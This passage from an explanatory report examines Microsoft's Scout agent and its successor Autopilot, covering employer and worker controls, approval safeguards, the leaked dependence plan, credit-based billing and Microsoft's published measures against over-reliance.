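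Microsoft's *Admin access overview* lists two stages of setup that an organisation must complete before anyone can sign in. First, an administrator enrols the organisation in Frontier and chooses whether to give access to everyone, named users or nobody. Second, the administrator sets a policy in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company devices, and completes an attestation and opt-in form. The administrator also makes sure users have GitHub Copilot licences. Workers then download the app and sign in. If the administrator has missed a step, the sign-in fails without a clear explanation.

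The employer, not the person who will use Scout, gives the "opt-in attestation" mentioned in the launch post. The attestation concerns data more than dependence. Microsoft requires it because Scout can send material outside Microsoft 365 to AI models run by other companies, where some of the usual protections for company data do not apply. The instructions do not describe any separate consent from the worker whose email might be sent.

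Administrators can limit the device policy to a pilot group or apply it to every device. Microsoft's setup guide still uses the old product name for the key setting, "Allow Clawpilot Frontier access". Without it, workers may see a waiting-list screen and be unable to sign in.

| Decision | Employer | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to allow Scout | Enrols, sets the device policy and signs the attestation | Installs the app and signs in |
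| Whether to send data to outside AI models | Opts in for the whole organisation | No separate choice described |
| Whether to approve a sensitive action | Sets limits on what Scout can reach | Approves it once, always allows it or denies it |
| Whether to allow background work | Can disable or restrict it | Chooses the task, schedule and permissions |
| When to stop | Can remove a user's access | Can pause or cancel a task |

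Workers have the most control over individual actions, since they can refuse any that Scout asks them to approve. Microsoft leaves automatic approval off by default, so a new user who wants it has to turn it on for each type of action. This safeguards against an agent that misunderstands an instruction.

Microsoft's descriptions of the safeguard vary, however. In the launch post, the company says only that sensitive actions "can require a human to sign off". Shahine went further, telling Runtime that the user has to approve every action that changes something and opt in to basically every feature. In Semafor's *Microsoft launches AI assistant powered by OpenClaw*, he said that users could choose to approve actions ahead of time. The "Always allow" button fits this last account best.

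The claim that users opt in to basically every feature is also too strong for the preview. Microsoft's default settings let Scout search a user's Microsoft 365 data and ask to run commands on the computer, though the commands still go through the permission system.

Employers can also see much of what an agent does. Shahine told Runtime that managing Scout is "like managing a person", and that a company's IT department can audit and report on it as it would on an employee. Scout keeps its memories in the worker's OneDrive, inside the employer's Microsoft 365 system. Microsoft says it supports requests to move personal data, but does not say whether another agent could use Scout's memories. Someone who changed jobs would probably have to leave behind much of what the agent had learned.

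None of these controls lets workers decide how much their jobs come to depend on Scout. If an accounts team prepares 20 client reports a week and its manager raises the target to 25 after Scout arrives, each accountant can still press "Deny" on any email the agent drafts. But an accountant who stops using Scout may miss the target, and an administrator who removes it could leave the whole team unable to meet it. The choice in Microsoft's statement is useful, but it covers only what the agent does, not whether workers rely on it.

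Employers could reduce this risk. Stash told Barry that most Microsoft customers already depend on the company, so technology chiefs should manage that dependence deliberately instead of trying to avoid it. She mostly advises classifying data and tightening permissions. A company could go further by keeping written instructions for any work it delegates to Scout, so that staff could do the work themselves if Scout failed or became too expensive.

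In the meantime, employers may well restrict Scout to save money, whatever their workers prefer. Shahine acknowledged to Runtime that the best models are expensive to run. He would not tell Semafor or Runtime what Microsoft planned to charge for Scout. During the preview, it drew on the monthly credits in an employer's GitHub Copilot subscription.

### What happened to the authors

Neither Shahine nor Werner is known to have commented publicly on the "addicted" wording. Shahine gave interviews to Semafor and Runtime in the week of the launch, but the published articles cover security, cost and delegation, not the leaked plan.

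An early August copy of Shahine's list of press coverage links to several interviews about Scout, including a long one with Werner, but does not include 404 Media's reports or any response to them. In one entry, Shahine writes that he and "the skeptics" are "looking at different experiments", but "the skeptics" seems to mean people who doubt the value of AI agents.

There is no sign that either man lost his job over the plan. The home page of Shahine's website still said in early August that he led the team behind Scout, and Microsoft's *Omar Shahine posts*, a page with his official biography, said the same a few days later. Web pages can be out of date, but if Microsoft had publicly removed him, it would have had two months to correct its page. There is less information about Werner. Microsoft's history of the project, which presents the two men as Scout's creators, was still online in September.

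Microsoft may have reprimanded the writers privately, or Nadella may have decided that the problem was a badly chosen word. He may also have been angrier about the leak than about the plan, since his remark about working elsewhere covered both the writers and the leaker. None of the reports says whether Microsoft identified the leaker.

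## What Microsoft released after the leak

Microsoft kept developing Scout after the leak. By December 2026 it had built the agent into its main Copilot app, apparently under the name Autopilot, and was charging for it by usage.

### From Scout to Autopilot

Microsoft had already called Scout "our first Autopilot agent" in its launch post on 2 June, so the new name probably wasn't an attempt to escape the publicity about addiction. Fortune (2026) wrote in August that Microsoft was racing to finish a "super app" with chat, coding tools and a feature known internally as Autopilot. Fortune said it had first reported these plans in May.

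In an internal Microsoft memo from the summer, Executive Vice President Jacob Andreou wrote that his team had "stripped out what wasn't working" from Copilot so that it could focus on "real work", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*. New background agents would handle tasks such as scheduling and email summaries, and customers would pay extra for the added features.

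On 25 September, Microsoft announced the new Copilot, which has three parts called Home, Code and Autopilot. *Microsoft’s new Copilot app adds coding and an always-on Autopilot agent* (Constantin, 2026) states that Autopilot was "previously called Scout". *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* (Millward, 2026) calls it "a renamed and revamped version of Scout".

A small detail from Ignite, Microsoft's November conference, supports them. The Autopilot that Microsoft demonstrated on stage was named Sebastian, according to *Microsoft Copilot Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026). Shahine had told GeekWire in the spring that his ClawPilot assistant was called Sebastien.

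Microsoft planned a private preview of Autopilot for the end of September. On 17 November, Spataro (2026), in *Copilot at Microsoft Ignite*, announced that it was "beginning to roll out to Frontier customers today". Home became generally available the same day and Code was to follow within weeks, but Spataro's summary of the releases gave no date for Autopilot's general availability. Office Watch's *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) counted 215 features among the conference announcements, only 76 of them ready for general use, and listed Autopilot among those that need Frontier membership, an extra licence or both. By early December, most customers with access had used the agent for less than three weeks, too short a time to show whether they would come to depend on it.

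### What Autopilot does

Copilot now offers three ways to hand work to AI, which Quickenden distinguishes by how long the work lasts. Chat answers a question immediately. Cowork completes one job with several steps. Autopilot handles an ongoing responsibility for days or weeks.

The user gives the agent a name, a role and a goal. Quickenden's example of a goal is "Keep me on top of the things that need my attention this week." A chatbot would respond with a single summary, while Autopilot could watch for relevant activity all week, keep track of the user's promises, prepare material and ask for a decision when it needs one. Millward adds that it can follow up on message threads, run recurring work and return to a project later without a prompt.

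Autopilot has its own identity, memory and workspace. Scout already had an account and a memory. The workspace is presumably where Autopilot keeps unfinished work. The larger change is that Autopilot runs in the cloud, whereas Scout relied on a desktop app for much of what it could reach.

In the Ignite demonstration, Sebastian drafted 40 replies to Teams messages, ranked them and queued them for its owner to edit. If each reply took two minutes to write and 15 seconds to check, the owner would spend 10 minutes instead of 80. But an owner checking that quickly could miss a wrong date or a promise they can't keep, and with 40 drafts waiting, they may be tempted to approve them unread.

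Colleagues can also mention an Autopilot in Teams and Outlook, as they would a person, so people other than its owner could come to depend on it. If a project manager's agent answers questions about deadlines while the manager is away, the rest of the team may stop tracking deadlines themselves. The manager could then not give up the agent without disrupting their work. The quoted parts of the plan describe an assistant for one person and do not mention this possibility.

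Constantin quotes Andreou as saying that the autonomy and flexibility that make a long-running agent amazing also make it "absolutely terrifying to an IT admin". To address this concern, Microsoft combines access controls and approval requirements with Agent 365, a service that shows companies what their agents are doing.

### The plan and the product compared

Microsoft's releases resemble parts of the leaked plan. The first phase is easier to compare with them than the other two, which reporters have paraphrased but not quoted.

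| Part of the plan | What Microsoft released | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Phase one: a standalone app | Scout's desktop app in June, then an agent inside Copilot | Close in June, loose from September |
| Phase one: skills and tools | Scout's built-in skills, then more skills and plug-ins for Copilot | Close |
| Phase one: daily dependence | An agent that can work every day without a prompt | Loose, since running daily is not the same as being hard to give up |
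| Phase two: connections to other AI tools (paraphrase) | One app containing Autopilot, Chat, Cowork and Code | Close to the paraphrase |
| Phase three: new features (paraphrase) | Cloud hosting and goals that last for weeks | The plan's known text is too thin to compare |

The skills match the plan's details most closely. The plan named finance, legal, operations and HR staff among its intended users, and in November Spataro announced plug-ins and skills for sales, service, finance and legal teams. The plan also described ClawPilot as a product for "knowledge workers". Microsoft's partner chief, Nicole Dezen, used the same term for the people who would benefit from Code, in a statement quoted in *Microsoft Copilot Home, Code and Autopilot* (Quickenden, 2026), but the term is so common in the industry that the overlap means little.

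The summary line quoted from the internal documents ends with an "agentic platform", which fits Copilot as a whole better than it fits Autopilot, one of the agents available in Copilot. In September Nadella described Copilot as "a new OS for work". It is a platform in the ordinary sense because companies can build their own apps in Copilot, or with other developers' tools, and run them on a Microsoft service called Copilot Managed Runtime.

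None of these matches shows that Microsoft followed the plan. One would expect almost any successful experiment at a company that sells an office suite to start as a separate app and be integrated later. Project Lobster's known purpose was to bring OpenClaw to Microsoft 365, so an outsider could have predicted the integration without seeing the plan. The super app was also much larger than Scout, and Shahine's team may have had to fit into it regardless of what its own document proposed.

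The released functions provide equally little evidence of the aim of phase one, because a team would want memory, background work and a large collection of skills whether it was trying to make people dependent or simply to build a good assistant.

### What customers pay for

*Microsoft Enables Consumption Billing By Default For Copilot Business* (Millward, 2026) describes two ways Microsoft now charges for its business AI. A monthly licence for each user covers everyday work, while long-running agent work can use Copilot Credits, which Microsoft bills separately. The $30 licence does not cover Autopilot, which Microsoft presumably charges for through these credits.

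Microsoft's *Copilot Credits licensing guidance* sets the standard price at one cent per credit. Customers who pay a year in advance get a discount, from 5% on 300,000 credits to 20% on 300 million. The number of credits a job uses depends on the AI model, the computing needed to keep the agent running, the information it consults and the actions it takes. The guidance gives no rate for Autopilot, so the following example uses an invented number of credits per run.

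A sales manager gives her agent three recurring jobs.

| Job | Runs per month | Credits per run (invented) | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the inbox each morning | 20 | 50 | $10 |
| Prepare notes for a meeting | 100 | 20 | $20 |
| Write a weekly sales report | 4 | 250 | $10 |
| Total | 124 | | $40 |

If she spends half as long reading the results, her employer still pays $40. If she has the agent sort her inbox eight times a day instead of once, that job alone costs $80 and the total rises to $110, even if she never looks at the extra results.

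Microsoft therefore earns more when she delegates more work, not when she spends more time on screen, and it profits even from jobs of little value, such as the seven extra inbox checks.

Customers who watch their bills will try to limit their use, and Microsoft does advertise ways to spend less. Spataro says Copilot can automatically choose a cheaper model for a simple task. Microsoft claims in its licensing guidance that Work IQ can cut some of the text an AI model has to process by up to 80%, which saves credits. But unused credits on the prepaid plan expire at the end of the year, so a department with 50,000 left in the final month has a reason to find work for its agents.

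Chris Regan of B&R Business Solutions, a reseller, told Millward that some unexpected users of AI agents exhaust their quota a week into the month and then repeatedly ask for an increase. They may have come to depend on the agents, or the quota may have been too small for their work. Regan was speaking about AI agents in general, around the time Autopilot was due to enter private preview. Regan also said most customers stayed within what their licences included.

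Microsoft plans to turn on usage-based billing by default when small and midsize businesses buy new Copilot Business licences through its resellers. Each user would have an adjustable limit of 4,000 credits a month, according to Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing To Dec. 1*. Those credits cost $40, as much as the manager's three jobs. Heil (2026), in *Copilot Spending Policies*, calculates that a company with 100 users could owe $4,000 a month on top of its licences.

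Heil wrote on 10 November that new purchases already came with this billing switched on. But on 4 November, Millward (2026) had reported in *Microsoft Delays Default Copilot Usage-Based Billing Again, Citing Partner Feedback* that Microsoft had postponed the default a second time, to between January and March 2027. Dezen says the default will reduce "billing friction". It would also let employees start delegating work that incurs charges before their employer had deliberately set a budget, though it is unclear whether it will cover Autopilot.

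### Measures against over-reliance

Microsoft's published advice on over-reliance deals mainly with people trusting an agent's work when it is wrong, rather than being unable to manage without the agent. *Responsible AI*, a Microsoft guide for product designers, includes the principle "Prevent overreliance on AI" and tells designers to support users' judgement. The stated goal is "appropriate trust".

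Microsoft is stricter about unattended work in Scout's documentation, where it tells users to use modes without step-by-step approval only for "low-risk scenarios", and only after reviewing the task and the data involved. That advice dates from Scout's preview and may not apply to Autopilot, whose main attraction is that it can work unattended for weeks.

Measures against dependence might include usage limits, reminders, ways to move work elsewhere, and checks on how well people cope without the product. Microsoft publishes material relevant to most of these, but usually for another purpose.

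| Possible measure | What Microsoft publishes | Bearing on dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Usage limits | Spending limits, budgets, alerts and hard caps | They can restrict delegation, but their purpose is to control costs |
| Feedback to the user | Credits used, credits remaining and past usage | It shows spending, not lost practice |
| Reminders to do some work unaided | None in the Scout FAQ or the billing overview | None |
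| Export of workflows and memory | Support for requests to move personal data | No promise that another agent could use the result |
| Measures of reliance | None among the four areas in which Microsoft evaluates Scout | None |

The limits are the most developed of these measures. Microsoft's *Managing AI experiences enabled by usage-based billing* presents them as a way to prevent overspending. A hard cap could also reveal dependence by accident. If a team's credits ran out on the 20th, its manager would soon learn which jobs nobody could still do by hand. The team would be much like the experimental participants who lost their AI assistant without warning, but with real deadlines. A planned week without the agent would provide the same information at less risk.

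Administrators can also use Microsoft's cost dashboard to find "high-intensity users". The label refers to spending, so an analyst who runs one expensive report a month could rank above a colleague who uses a few credits every day and could not work without the agent. An employer could still use the list to decide which employees to ask about their reliance on the agent.

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) promises governance that "remains effective" as AI and its uses change. That promise could cover dependence on agents, but it includes no limit or test that a customer could check.

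Exporting an agent's work may matter more now that the agent runs in the cloud. Scout stored its automation instructions on the worker's own computer, while Autopilot has a workspace on Microsoft's servers. A company that wanted to keep these instructions under its own control could run OpenClaw itself. OpenClaw Enterprise, a version with the security and management functions that large organisations need, was still unfinished in November, and Quickenden reports that its developers intended it only for internal pilots.
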